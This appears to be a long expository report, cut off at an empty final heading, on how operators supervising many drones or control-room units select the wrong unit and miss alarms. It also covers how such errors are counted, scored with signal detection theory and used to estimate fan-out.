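# Selecting the Wrong Unit and Missing Alarms When One Operator Supervises Many

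## How supervising many units leads to wrong selections and missed alarms

In supervisory control, automation runs each machine while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Nuclear plant crews and drone operators work this way for much of a shift. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) describes a change from several operators for one aircraft to one operator for several. When one person has many units (separately controlled things, such as drones or reactor trains) on the same screens, the two errors that matter most are wrong-object selection, in which the operator acts on a unit other than the intended one, and missed alarms, which are warnings that nobody answers in time.

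Suppose one operator supervises twelve drones on a survey. Drone 7's route crosses airspace that has just closed, so the operator has to reroute it. Halfway through that job, a low-battery warning appears for drone 4. If the operator does not choose a landing site within sixty seconds, drone 4 comes down wherever it is. All twelve drones have the same icon on the map and the same panel of buttons.

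The sixty seconds are invented, but the figure of twelve drones has some basis in research. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell refer to simulations in which operators controlled one to twelve unmanned aircraft. Johnson and colleagues cite early studies in which one person could directly control only four or five vehicles but supervise about twelve. The figure is uncertain because Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, describe what appears to be the same experiment as one on missiles, with a limit of sixteen.

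### The steps of an intervention

Rerouting drone 7 looks like a single act. It has six steps, and a different error belongs to nearly every one.

| Step | What the operator does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees or hears that a drone needs attention | Missed alarm: the warning for drone 4 runs out |
| Identify | Works out which drone has the problem | Wrong-object selection from a false belief: the operator thinks drone 1 is the one nearing closed airspace |
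| Select | Clicks that drone | Wrong-object selection by a slip: the operator means drone 7 and clicks drone 1 |
| Read the mode | Sees how the drone will treat the next command | Mode error |
| Act | Draws the new route and sends it | Wrong route, or the right route too late |
| Check | Confirms that drone 7 has turned and no other drone has | The earlier error goes uncaught |

A mode is a state of the machine that changes what an input does. Suppose a click on the map turns a drone immediately when it is flying by direct command, but adds a stop to the end of its route when it is following a stored plan. If an operator clicks a safe point while drone 7 is following its plan, the drone continues towards the closed airspace. This is a mode error, because the click would have been right in the other mode.

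The steps for one drone can also interfere with the steps for another. An operator can notice drone 4's warning immediately and still miss the deadline because drone 7 took fifty of the sixty seconds. Or the operator can respond to the warning on time but click drone 5 by accident. Drone 5 then lands unnecessarily while drone 4's time runs out, so the wrong selection also causes a missed alarm.

Monk, Rorie and colleagues had pilots carry out almost this sequence in a NASA simulation, reported in *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Fifteen active-duty drone pilots (sixteen according to the abstract) flew one, three or five simulated aircraft and had to keep each clear of other traffic. When a conflict threatened an aircraft the pilot was not looking at, an alert sounded and a banner changed on that aircraft's small panel. The pilot had to click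 the panel to bring the aircraft into focus, enter a new heading or altitude in its steering window, and press Send.

Research on nuclear plants supports dividing the work this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) reviewed thousands of papers and reports and identified five functions: detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and teamwork. Each has its own immediate causes of failure. Checking is not a separate function on that list, but the psychologist James Reason includes it in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. He describes a person forming a plan, holding the intention in memory, carrying it out and monitoring the result, and points out that an omission can start at any of these stages.

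### What the supervisor has to know

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided supervisory control into five roles, which Chen and colleagues list in order. The supervisor plans before the automation starts, instructs it, monitors it, intervenes where necessary, and learns from the outcome for the next round. Supervisors notice alarms while monitoring, and select a unit and act on it when they intervene. Monitoring takes up most of the time on a quiet shift and leaves little trace in the logs.

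How much the automation does before asking affects what happens when an operator misses a warning. Under management by consent, the automation waits for approval before it acts, so an unanswered request leaves a drone waiting. Under management by exception, the automation acts, in some systems after a fixed delay, unless the operator overrules it. If the operator doesn't respond, the drone carries out a plan that nobody has reviewed.

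To intervene well, the operator needs to know what the units are doing, what it means and what they will do next. This is called situation awareness, and Mica Endsley, whose definition most of this literature uses, divided it into perception, comprehension and projection. For drone 4, perception is seeing that the battery symbol has turned amber. Comprehension is realising that the drone cannot get home on its remaining charge, and projection is working out that it will be over a reservoir when the sixty seconds end. An operator can see the amber symbol without realising either of these things.

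With twelve drones, the operator needs all of this for each drone and for the survey as a whole, and what they know about drone 4 goes out of date while they attend to drone 7. Chen and colleagues review an experiment by Ruff and others in which operators handled one, two or four aircraft. Awareness fell as the number of aircraft rose, whether the operators flew by hand, approved the automation's proposals or could only veto them. It fell most sharply for those flying by hand.

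### Slips and mistakes

An operator who sends drone 1 on a detour that drone 7 needed may have made either a slip or a mistake, and the log entry is the same for both. In a slip, the operator has the right intention but carries it out wrongly, for example by clicking drone 1's icon when they meant to select drone 7. The error is a mistake if the intention itself was wrong, as when the operator misreads the map, believes drone 1 is in trouble, and selects it deliberately.

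Psychologists have long distinguished slips from mistakes. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about a thousand incidents, some two hundred of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as performing an action other than the intended one. Reason makes the same distinction, classifying an error as a slip or a lapse (a failure of memory) if the actions did not go as planned, and as a mistake if they did but the plan could not achieve its goal.

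Slips and mistakes need different remedies. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen to skilled people on familiar tasks, but better design can make them rarer and less harmful. For mistakes, its main remedy is training based on good procedures. Norman's earlier *Design rules based on analyses of human error* derived principles for designing computer systems from the kinds of slip people make with them. In the drone example, a prompt reading "Reroute drone 1?" gives the operator who slipped a chance to notice the wrong number, but the operator who made a mistake would agree to it. She needed a clearer map, or better training in reading it, before she chose a drone.

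Some errors don't fit neatly into one category, and HSE warns against forcing them to, since one event can have several causes that need several remedies. Mode errors are hard to place. Norman classes them as slips, although by his own account the person forms the intention and carries out the act properly, and only misclassifies the situation. He gives the example of a text editor with one mode for typing and another for commands. A user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the editor was in command mode deleted the entire manuscript and lost the normal means of undoing the deletion.

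Missed alarms also have several causes. The operator may not notice the warning for drone 4. Reason lists conditions that make this more likely, including preoccupation, haste, and having just spotted another problem nearby. An operator busy with drone 7 is in roughly that position. The operator may also notice the warning, plan to deal with it next, and then forget. A later reminder might prevent this kind of lapse, but a louder initial alarm would not. Or the operator may wrongly judge that the battery will last. Investigators need to find out which of these happened before choosing a fix.

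The last step, checking, depends on what the operator can see afterwards. Norman argues that people catch a slip only when some monitoring process finds a discrepancy between what they expected and what occurred. One of his informants poured orange juice into a coffee cup, drank it, and noticed only when she wanted coffee. A fleet display can hide a slip in the same way. Drone 1 accepts its new route and turns smoothly, and the operator, who expected to see a drone turn smoothly, finds no discrepancy.

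### What changes when one unit becomes many

Supervising more than one drone makes it possible to send a command to the wrong one. With twelve drones, each command has eleven possible wrong targets, and identical controls make it easy to select one of them. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an operator who has to close circuit breaker A but closes breaker B, the identical breaker right next to it. The operator is working by feel and may never look at A or read its label. Norman calls this kind of slip a description error. The person's idea of the target is too loose to single it out, so they act on something similar instead.

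An operator with two unfinished tasks can also swap their targets. Reason retells a story from *The Spectator* of 1711 about a man who had picked up an odd pebble to give to a friend. He took out his watch to tell the time, and soon afterwards he threw the watch into the Thames and put the pebble in his pocket. Similarly, an operator who means to land drone 4 and reroute drone 7 could land drone 7 and reroute drone 4.

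The units also share screen space, and what the screen shows may depend on which of them the operator has selected. In the NASA simulation, the traffic display showed conflict information only relative to the selected aircraft. If another of the pilot's own aircraft flew within range of it, that aircraft appeared on the map as intruding traffic, so the meaning of a symbol depended on which aircraft the pilot had last selected. Many other systems split information across camera feeds, telemetry panels and flat maps. In its survey of earlier work, *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality table for controlling drone fleets, gives this fragmentation as one reason operators struggle to keep track of where everything is.

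Operators who supervise many units must also switch between them, and Chen and colleagues report from basic research that people respond more slowly and make more errors just after switching tasks. In one robot-control game, switching added several seconds to each response. A cue or a moment to prepare may reduce these effects. Reason also notes that someone who returns to a half-finished sequence after an interruption can misjudge how much was done, and then skip a step, such as pressing Send for drone 7, or repeat one.

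Operators also miss changes when they switch between units. In an experiment by Parasuraman and others that Chen and colleagues describe, participants watched video from just two vehicles, one aerial and one ground, and had to report whenever a target icon moved on the map. They missed most of the moves. Detection was worst when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment, but participants also missed changes while they were occupied with the aircraft.

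Warnings also compete for the operator's attention. Monk and colleagues found that pilots took an average of 12.1 seconds from alert to first avoiding manoeuvre with one aircraft, 15.0 with three and 15.2 with five. Going from three aircraft to five made almost no difference, but two alerts at once greatly delayed the response to one of them. Pilots usually dealt with the aircraft in focus first, and took 29.9 seconds to respond to the alert on the other aircraft, compared with 15.1 seconds when an alert of that kind came alone. The display's yellow bands marked headings that would bring an aircraft too close to another within 25 to 55 seconds, so a 30-second response uses up much of that margin, if not all of it. The pilots still kept safe separation overall, but their efficiency on the survey tasks fell drastically as aircraft were added.

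A deadline can also change while the operator's attention is elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues analysed a general model of a multi-drone system in which software proposes plans and a person approves them, and found 130 scenarios that could lead to harm. In one, a request becomes urgent after it reaches the operator, but nothing on the screen marks the change. In another, the software revises its proposal so often that the operator never finishes reviewing one. In both cases, approval comes too late. Because these scenarios come from reasoning about a model, they don't show how often such failures occur in practice.

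### How far the evidence goes

Some researchers dispute that supervising more units worsens performance. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested working pilots from the delivery company Wing on Wing's simulator, first with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air and later with 80 to 100. They found no significant difference in overall workload, and situation awareness was good to very good throughout. They conclude that the results "debunk" the traditional theory about the number of units, which they trace to ground robots of the early 2010s.

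That conclusion is too strong for the data. Six pilots provided data for the condition with the most drones, and a comparison that small can easily miss a real difference. That condition also always came in the second session, when pilots had already had an hour's practice. Wing was a partner in the work, and the team had predicted no effect. More importantly, the pilots mainly watched the display of nearby crewed aircraft, and the expected response to bad weather was to pause the whole operation, which does not require picking one drone out of a hundred. The study is decent evidence that a large, highly automated fleet need not overload its supervisor, but it has little bearing on wrong-object selection.

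Much of the other evidence has a similar gap. Monk and colleagues timed responses to alerts but did not list clicks on the wrong aircraft among their measures. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) had eighteen people monitor ground vehicles and drones for hazards, and measured awareness and workload by questionnaire. These ratings may well correlate with wrong selections and missed alarms, but they are not counts of either. Few studies measure both errors in the same task, which is unfortunate because reducing one probably increases the other. An operator rushing to meet drone 4's deadline is likely to click less carefully, and if an experiment records only speed, the faster response will look like an improvement.

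The evidence also comes from particular settings: aviation, nuclear plants, hospitals and drone simulators. The NRC review concentrated on experienced crews following written procedures. Their work is very different from that of a lone operator improvising a detour, and even more different from supervising software agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with limited human direction). Johnson and colleagues observe that a simulation reveals only what it was designed to test, and that simulation studies tend to assume fixed configurations, few adverse conditions and reliable automation. In the field, an operator may have to supervise twelve drones while one of them is unreliable.

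## Counting wrong selections and missed alarms

A human error probability is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Deciding what counts as an opportunity is the hard part. If the operator of the twelve drones sends 400 commands in an eight-hour shift and two go to the wrong drone, the error rate is 0.005 per command, 0.0025 per click if each command takes two clicks, or 0.25 per hour. Comparing one site's errors per click with another's errors per command would make two sites with the same error rate look different.

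For wrong-object selection, the most useful opportunity to count is each time the operator had to choose one unit among several and command it. Commands sent while only one drone was flying should be excluded, because the operator couldn't have picked the wrong one. Opportunities should also be defined by the task rather than the interface. Kim, Park and Presley's *Findings from APR1400 Human Reliability Data Analysis* describes how Korean researchers took their opportunities from the instructions in nuclear plant procedures, so that the count stays the same when the interface changes. If they had counted clicks, a redesign that doubled the clicks per task could have halved the measured error rate even if the number of errors stayed the same.

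Incident reports count errors but not the opportunities to make them, so they can't provide an error rate. The US National Quality Forum (NQF) endorses measures of healthcare quality, and its *Measure Worksheet 2723* cites an analysis of 7,613 wrong-patient errors reported by 181 healthcare organisations. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many orders those organisations placed. The error count is also badly incomplete. In one study that the worksheet cites, voluntary reports picked up 4 of 393 adverse events, and in a federal investigation they picked up 8 of 120. If reports fall from one year to the next, operators may be making fewer errors or just reporting fewer of them.

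### Rates from nuclear control rooms

Nuclear risk assessments need a probability of error for each important operator action, so researchers in that industry have long counted opportunities for error as well as errors. Many of their methods rest on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a handbook published in 1983. *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) dates THERP's data from the early 1960s to the early 1980s. Most of the data came from outside the nuclear industry, and many values were expert judgements.

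*Basic Human Error Probabilities in Advanced MCRs when Using Soft Control* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2012) estimates error probabilities for soft controls, which are on-screen controls that work through software. Twenty-one nuclear engineering students handled a simulated steam generator tube rupture, an accident in which reactor coolant leaks into the steam system. The researchers recorded errors on a checklist based on a task analysis. They counted 11 wrong-object errors (a probability of 0.00935) and one mode confusion (0.00085). The human reliability method THERP gives a probability of 0.003 or 0.005 for selection errors.

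The paper doesn't state the number of opportunities, but dividing 11 by 0.00935 gives about 1,176, or 56 for each student. If those opportunities were independent, the 95% interval for the wrong-object error rate runs from about 0.005 to 0.017. The interval excludes THERP's 0.003 and barely includes its 0.005.

The trials were probably not independent, since two or three confused students could have made most of the 11 errors. If the correlation between trials by the same student was only 0.05, the standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + 55 × 0.05, or 3.75. That leaves the equivalent of about 314 independent trials and an interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.028, which includes both THERP values. Jang and colleagues concluded that soft controls had no significant effect on wrong-object errors, and their data can't support a stronger claim in either direction.

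The mode confusion rate of 0.00085 has a different problem, which is its denominator. Lee, Kim and Kang (2010), in *Human Error Analysis for Operation Executions in Advanced Main Control Rooms*, use "mode confusion" to mean a mode error, which can happen only where a control window has more than one mode, but the rate is one error divided by all 1,176 operations. If only a tenth of those operations involved such a window, the rate per opportunity would be about 0.0085, close to the rate for wrong objects.

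Lee and colleagues also treat a wrong selection as recoverable if the operator notices and corrects it, and they list such recoveries among the causes of a "delayed operation". Some of the seven delayed operations in the student experiment may therefore have begun as wrong selections.

Later figures come from licensed operators. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's Human Reliability Data Extraction (HuREX) project collects counts of errors and opportunities for error from training sessions on full-scale simulators. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports on 165 sessions in digital control rooms between 2017 and 2019, and on a separate experiment in which 36 students and 36 licensed operators worked alone on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which Jang's students had also used. The table compares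 the results for simple control actions, such as closing a valve, with Jang's. The intervals are this report's own calculations and assume independent trials.

| People and simulator | Error counted | Errors / opportunities | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Compact Nuclear Simulator, 2012 | Wrong object | 11 / 1,176 | 0.0094 | 0.0047–0.017 |
| Students, Compact Nuclear Simulator, later experiment | Wrong device or wrong direction | 6 / 963 | 0.0062 | 0.0023–0.014 |
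| Licensed operators, Compact Nuclear Simulator | Wrong device or wrong direction | 0 / 1,041 | 0 | 0–0.0035 |
| Licensed crews, full-scale simulator (HuREX) | Wrong device or wrong direction | 3 / 2,762 | 0.0011 | 0.0002–0.0032 |

Licensed operators appear to make fewer of these errors than students. The HuREX count of three errors may overstate wrong selections, because in some or all of these cases the operator may have turned the right valve the wrong way. The same crews left out a simple control action 34 times, so omissions were much more common than wrong selections.

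The definitions differ too. HuREX counts an action as an error only if it leads to an inappropriate component operation, procedure change or communication outside the control room. Kim and colleagues explain that the data would not include an operator who opened the wrong screen and soon found the right one. They also credit the operators' training and a display on which every screen is one or two steps from the main one. A designer can use the HuREX rate to roughly estimate how often a trained crew's wrong action takes effect, but it poorly predicts how often a lone drone operator will click the wrong icon.

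HuREX contains 1,387 alarm checks, with no omissions and one error. In a typical check, a procedure tells the operator to see whether a particular signal is active on the alarm panel. This is easier than noticing an unexpected alarm while busy with something else, so these counts don't show how often operators miss such alarms.

### Finding wrong selections in a log

Simulator sessions are expensive and produce few errors. Hospitals have a cheaper source, because their electronic record systems log every order a clinician places. A doctor who orders an X-ray for the wrong patient and notices will usually cancel it and order it again for the right one, and that sequence is easy to search for. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, describe the method, called retract-and-reorder. In outline, an analyst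 does the following:

1. Extract every order with its time, clinician and patient, leaving out batch orders and orders that the computer generated.
2. Keep the orders that the same clinician cancelled within 10 minutes.
3. From these, keep the ones that the clinician placed again for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.
4. Divide the number of these events by all the orders placed in the period.

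To check the method, researchers telephoned clinicians soon after the events. They confirmed 170 of 223 events as wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value of 76.2% (95% interval 70.6% to 81.9%). NQF gives a range of 76.2% to 81.2% across published studies. Some of the remaining events are coincidences, as when a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then places the same order for the next patient. A raw count therefore needs adjusting. Five New York emergency departments had 5,637 events in 3,457,342 orders, or 163 per 100,000. If 76.2% of those events were real errors, the rate was about 124 wrong-patient orders per 100,000.

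The predictive value describes only the events that the search flags, and the search can flag only errors that the clinician corrected. It misses errors that nobody notices, because there is no cancellation to find. It also misses an order that the clinician cancels after eleven minutes, or one that somebody else cancels. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) describes a study in which pharmacists had cancelled nearly half of the medication ordering errors identified.

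Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* that 2% of wrong-patient imaging errors reach the patient. Among 293,039 orders for imaging with radiation, they found 148 retract-and-reorder events and three cases, reported to a New York state system, in which the wrong patient received radiation. With only three cases, the 95% interval is about 0.4% to 6%. The true share could well be higher, because the three cases came from incident reports, which tend to miss errors. It could also be quite different on a drone display, which has no equivalent of the radiographer who meets the patient before the order takes effect.

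This limitation matters most when someone uses the measure to judge a new display. If a redesign makes wrong selections harder to notice, operators will correct fewer of them, and the measured rate will fall while the real rate stays the same or rises. Hospital trials of identity checks have used this measure as their main outcome, so a lower rate in those trials would not by itself show fewer wrong selections.

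Asking people to label their own errors may not improve the count. Some record systems require clinicians to give a reason when they void an order. In one study that Garrod and colleagues review, the label "wrong patient" was accurate only about 48% of the time.

A fleet operator could run the same search on command logs, looking for commands that were sent to one drone, cancelled, and then sent to another. The time windows would have to be much shorter. For a related measure of wrong dosing frequency, Spector and colleagues compared windows of 5 minutes to cancel and 2 minutes to reorder with windows of 30 and 10 minutes. The longer windows raised the number of events from 5,643 to 13,186, while the predictive value fell only from 90% to 86%. The fleet operator would need similar interviews to find out how long the windows can be before coincidences outnumber errors. A mistaken landing may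 leave nothing to cancel, so those errors need a separate count.

### Scoring responses to alarms

An operator who responds to everything never misses an alarm, so a fair score needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of real problems the operator responded to. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events the operator treated as problems. Both rates measure the operator's performance. The alarm system's accuracy is a separate question that concerns how alarms are set.

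Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, which is how well the operator tells problems from harmless events, and a response criterion, which is how much evidence the operator wants before acting. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate, and *z* for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

- sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
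- criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive *c* means the operator is reluctant to respond, and a negative *c* means the operator responds readily. In this invented example, two operators each see 200 battery notices, 40 of which are real problems with a sixty-second deadline.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems answered | 36 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Harmless notices acted on | 32 of 160 | 8 of 160 |
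| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.12 | 2.17 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.22 | 0.56 |
| Real problems answered within 60 seconds | 27 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

On hit rate alone, B looks much worse than A. In fact they tell real problems from harmless notices about equally well, and B simply waits for stronger evidence. A clearer battery symbol might help both of them. B may also need to hear that losing a drone costs far more than an unnecessary check. (The formulas break down if an operator answers all 40 problems or none, because *z* is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of responses and 1 to the number of events before calculating each rate.)

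The last row accounts for late responses. Nine of A's 36 responses came after the deadline, when the drone was already coming down. Those count as missed alarms, so A's rate of timely answers is 0.675, below B's 0.70. Sensitivity and criterion don't measure timing, so a test must also record when each warning appeared, when the operator first responded, and when the right action took effect.

An average response time is not enough either. The 29.9-second average for one of two simultaneous alerts in the NASA simulation doesn't show how many responses came too late. If the analyst also leaves out unanswered alarms, the average improves every time an operator misses one.

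In *HRI-SA*, Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues (2026) measured delay more directly. Thirty people supervised simulated search-and-rescue robots, one in a tunnel and two in a cave. When a robot detected a possible sign of a casualty, such as a helmet or backpack, it added the object to a list for the operator to verify as soon as possible, and within a minute. Perceptual delay was the time from this request until the operator began checking. Comprehension delay started when a robot began to perform badly, for example at a passage too narrow for it to navigate alone, and ended when the operator took over or stopped it. This second measure includes cases where a robot needs help but raises no alarm, which would not appear in a log of alarms.

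Both measures can mislead when the operator never responded. Senaratne and colleagues used the end of the run as the response time for any request that nobody opened, so the recorded delay depends partly on how long the run lasted. For a robot in difficulty, timing also stops if the robot moves far enough past the obstacle without help. A problem that the operator missed can therefore have a shorter recorded delay than one that the operator fixed slowly. It would be safer to record and analyse these cases as unanswered.

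The dataset also records the longest outstanding delay every five seconds. In the part used for analysis, this delay exceeded 30 seconds at 1,155 of 7,226 points, or 16%. That is a share of time, not of requests, so a single request left for ten minutes would account for more than a hundred of those points. The paper's headline recall of about 92% is the recall of a computer model that predicts these delays from eye movements and the list of pending requests, not the operators' hit rate.

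### Testing a display before use

A display test has to give operators enough chances to make both errors. To test for wrong selections, the tester places similar drones near the target. For example, the script might call for a new route for drone 7 while drone 1 sits beside it with the same icon and battery colour. The script must specify the right target in advance so that the tester can tell a wrong selection from an odd decision. Asking the operator immediately afterwards, in neutral words, which drone they meant helps to separate slips, where they selected a drone they didn't intend, from mistakes, where they intended the wrong one. To test for missed alarms, the tester schedules warnings with known start times and deadlines, including some that appear while the operator is halfway through another job. The tester also mixes in harmless notices to measure the false-alarm rate.

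The true error rate can be above zero even when a test records no errors. If the true error probability is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving gives an upper 95% limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. A hundred selections without an error are therefore still compatible with a true rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.001, a team needs about 3,000 selections without an error. For the licensed operators who made no wrong-device or wrong-direction errors in 1,041 actions, this limit is 0.0029. The table above gives 0.0035 because it uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail.

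Comparing two displays takes even more trials. Suppose the old display has the student rate of 0.00935 and the new one halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, a team needs about 5,000 selections on each display, and more if the same few people supply them all. Lures raise the error rate, so the team can find the better display with a smaller test. But most selections in service are easier, so the rate on lures is not an estimate of the rate in service. To estimate the rate in service, the team needs ordinary selections in their ordinary proportions, and usually has to keep counting after the display enters use.

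Alarm tests have a similar weakness, because people respond more readily to events they expect. In signal detection theory, an ideal observer who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad sets the criterion to minimize errors. With operator A's sensitivity of 2.12, this observer catches about 66% of real problems when one notice in five is real, as in the example above, but only about 13% when one in a hundred is, even with the same display. Real operators generally shift their criterion in the same direction but by less, and they should catch more at both frequencies if they know that a miss is serious. Even so, a display that passes a test with an alarm every two minutes may do much worse on a night shift with one alarm.

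Existing simulator data probably have this problem too. All twenty HuREX training scenarios involve a fault, an accident or an earthquake, so the crews have good reason to expect trouble. Senaratne and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that people may be less alert in a simulation because nothing real is at risk. The two effects may not cancel out.

Testing at a realistic alarm frequency is slow. At one alarm an hour, 300 alarms take 300 hours of operator time, and even 300 timely answers out of 300 would only show that the miss rate is below about 1%. A reasonable compromise is to use frequent alarms to compare designs, run some long sessions with rare alarms, and report the alarm frequency beside every hit rate. Once the display is in service, evaluators can continue the count with test alarms rare enough that operators don't start to expect them.

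## How many units to give one operator

Realistic tests can take hundreds of hours, so a designer can't test every possible number of drones and needs to calculate a starting point. The usual calculation estimates fan-out, the number of units one operator can supervise without performance falling below a stated level.

### Calculating fan-out

Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone performs acceptably without the operator's attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then takes to bring it back to an acceptable state. Suppose each drone runs for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds. Each drone then has a 75-second cycle and uses 15 seconds of the operator's time in every cycle, or a fifth of it. Five drones use all of it. In general:

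- fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

With these numbers, fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. But an operator with five such drones has no spare time, and can keep them all working only if no two need help at once, because one would then have to wait.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell add waiting to the formula. They distinguish three kinds:

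- A drone waits while the operator works on its problem. This includes reorientation, the time the operator needs to recall what this drone was doing and why.
- A drone waits in a queue while the operator deals with another one.
- A drone waits because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help.

Interaction time already includes the first kind, so only the other two go into the waiting time (WT):

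- fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 15 seconds, fan-out falls from 5 to 60/30 + 1 = 3.

This formula treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That is reasonable for lost awareness, which Cummings and Mitchell recorded only when the operator was doing nothing else. It is harder to justify for queues, because while drone 4 waits, the operator is helping drone 7, and the formula has already counted that time as drone 7's interaction. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit and not a prediction, but this double counting could make that limit too low.

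Waiting time also depends on the number of drones, the quantity the formula is supposed to find. The table shows the size of this effect in a standard queueing model with one operator and a fixed number of drones. Neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed, with averages of 60 and 15 seconds. The model assumes that the operator takes requests in the order they arrive and never loses awareness.

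| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait in the queue | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 s | 3.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 12 s | 3.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 19 s | 2.8 |
| 12 | Nearly 100% | 105 s | 1.5 |

Three is the largest number of drones that one operator can handle by this estimate. Assigning four adds enough waiting time to lower the estimate to 3.2, which is less than the number assigned. With twelve, a sixty-second battery warning would usually expire before the operator reached it.

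Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. If each interaction took 15 seconds, an operator supervising twelve drones would stay below that level only if each drone could run unaided for about four minutes between interactions.

### An experiment with four drones

The waiting times in the model came from an experiment at MIT, which Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, describe in most detail. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Nine were serving officers or officer trainees, but none had operational drone experience. The operators had to get each drone to its targets on time, keep it out of threat areas and respond to changes in the orders. Three people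 used each of these levels of automation:

| Level | Help with the schedule | Arming and firing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of deadlines and arrival times | By the operator |
| Passive | A coloured timeline | By the operator |
| Active | The timeline, with likely busy periods highlighted and changes suggested | By the operator |
| Management by exception | The timeline | Automatic, unless the operator vetoes it within 30 seconds |

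In Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, every participant completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events that required a new plan and one with 13. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time.

In the busier session, adding the measured waits reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The 36% reduction was under management by exception, where operators had no routine firing to do. These reductions don't show that operators would fail with the lower numbers of drones, because everyone supervised four and any waiting lowers the estimate. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, while queues accounted for only 5% and 11%. Operators therefore mainly needed to notice sooner that a drone was waiting, and faster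 controls would have removed only a small part of the delay.

Mitchell and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation (−0.89) between this kind of waiting and the performance score. Some of that correlation comes from the scoring. An operator who forgot to fire left a drone circling, which added waiting time, and could also miss the target, which lowered the score.

Management by exception did best on several measures. It had the shortest total waiting time, and its operators understood the current situation best. In the busier session, they scored significantly higher than operators with active support, but not significantly higher than the other two groups.

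The active level was meant to reduce workload but produced the worst results. Operators using it kept asking for later deadlines to smooth out busy periods that the software predicted, some of them 10 to 15 minutes away, and neglected drones that needed help immediately. More automation therefore doesn't guarantee that operators can supervise more drones.

### How a missed check becomes an attack on the wrong target

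During each session, commanders withdrew some targets from the orders, announcing each withdrawal with a red message and a sound. The researchers counted every later attack on a withdrawn target as an error. In their summary, they call these targets friendly and say that management by exception led to more such attacks, but the counts only weakly support a difference between levels.

Operators made eight wrong attacks in all, seven in the busier session and one in the quieter one. Each operator nominally had three opportunities for this error in the busier session and two in the quieter one, so the rates were roughly 7 in 36 and 1 in 24. (The real number of opportunities varied, because an operator had to get a drone to the target first.) The difference between sessions was statistically significant, but the difference between levels of automation was not (*p* = 0.878). Manual operators made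 the most wrong attacks, and those using management by exception made more than those at the two middle levels. With three people in each group, one careless operator could have produced that pattern.

It is still clear how management by exception can cause such an attack. Suppose one drone enters a threat area, and the operator therefore misses a message withdrawing another drone's target. The second drone still has the target in its stored plan. When it arrives, a box lets the operator veto arming, and a later box lets the operator veto firing. If the operator overlooks both, the drone destroys the target. A missed alarm has then led to a wrong-target action without the operator selecting or clicking anything. Under manual control, the drone could not have attacked unless the operator had armed and fired its weapon.

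A 30-second veto window is also short for someone supervising several units. Pilots in the NASA simulation took an average of about 30 seconds to reach the second of two simultaneous alerts.

Cummings and Mitchell suggest that operators made errors partly because of automation bias, meaning they didn't look for evidence against what the computer was about to do. They conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable where a wrong automatic action would have severe consequences, and more suitable for passive missions such as reconnaissance. This advice is sensible, but the manual results show that requiring a person to fire is not enough to prevent errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that manual operators had fallen into an automatic scanning routine, or had too little time between the withdrawal and the planned attack. In either case, the operator would have fired without checking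 the latest orders.

### What the formula leaves out

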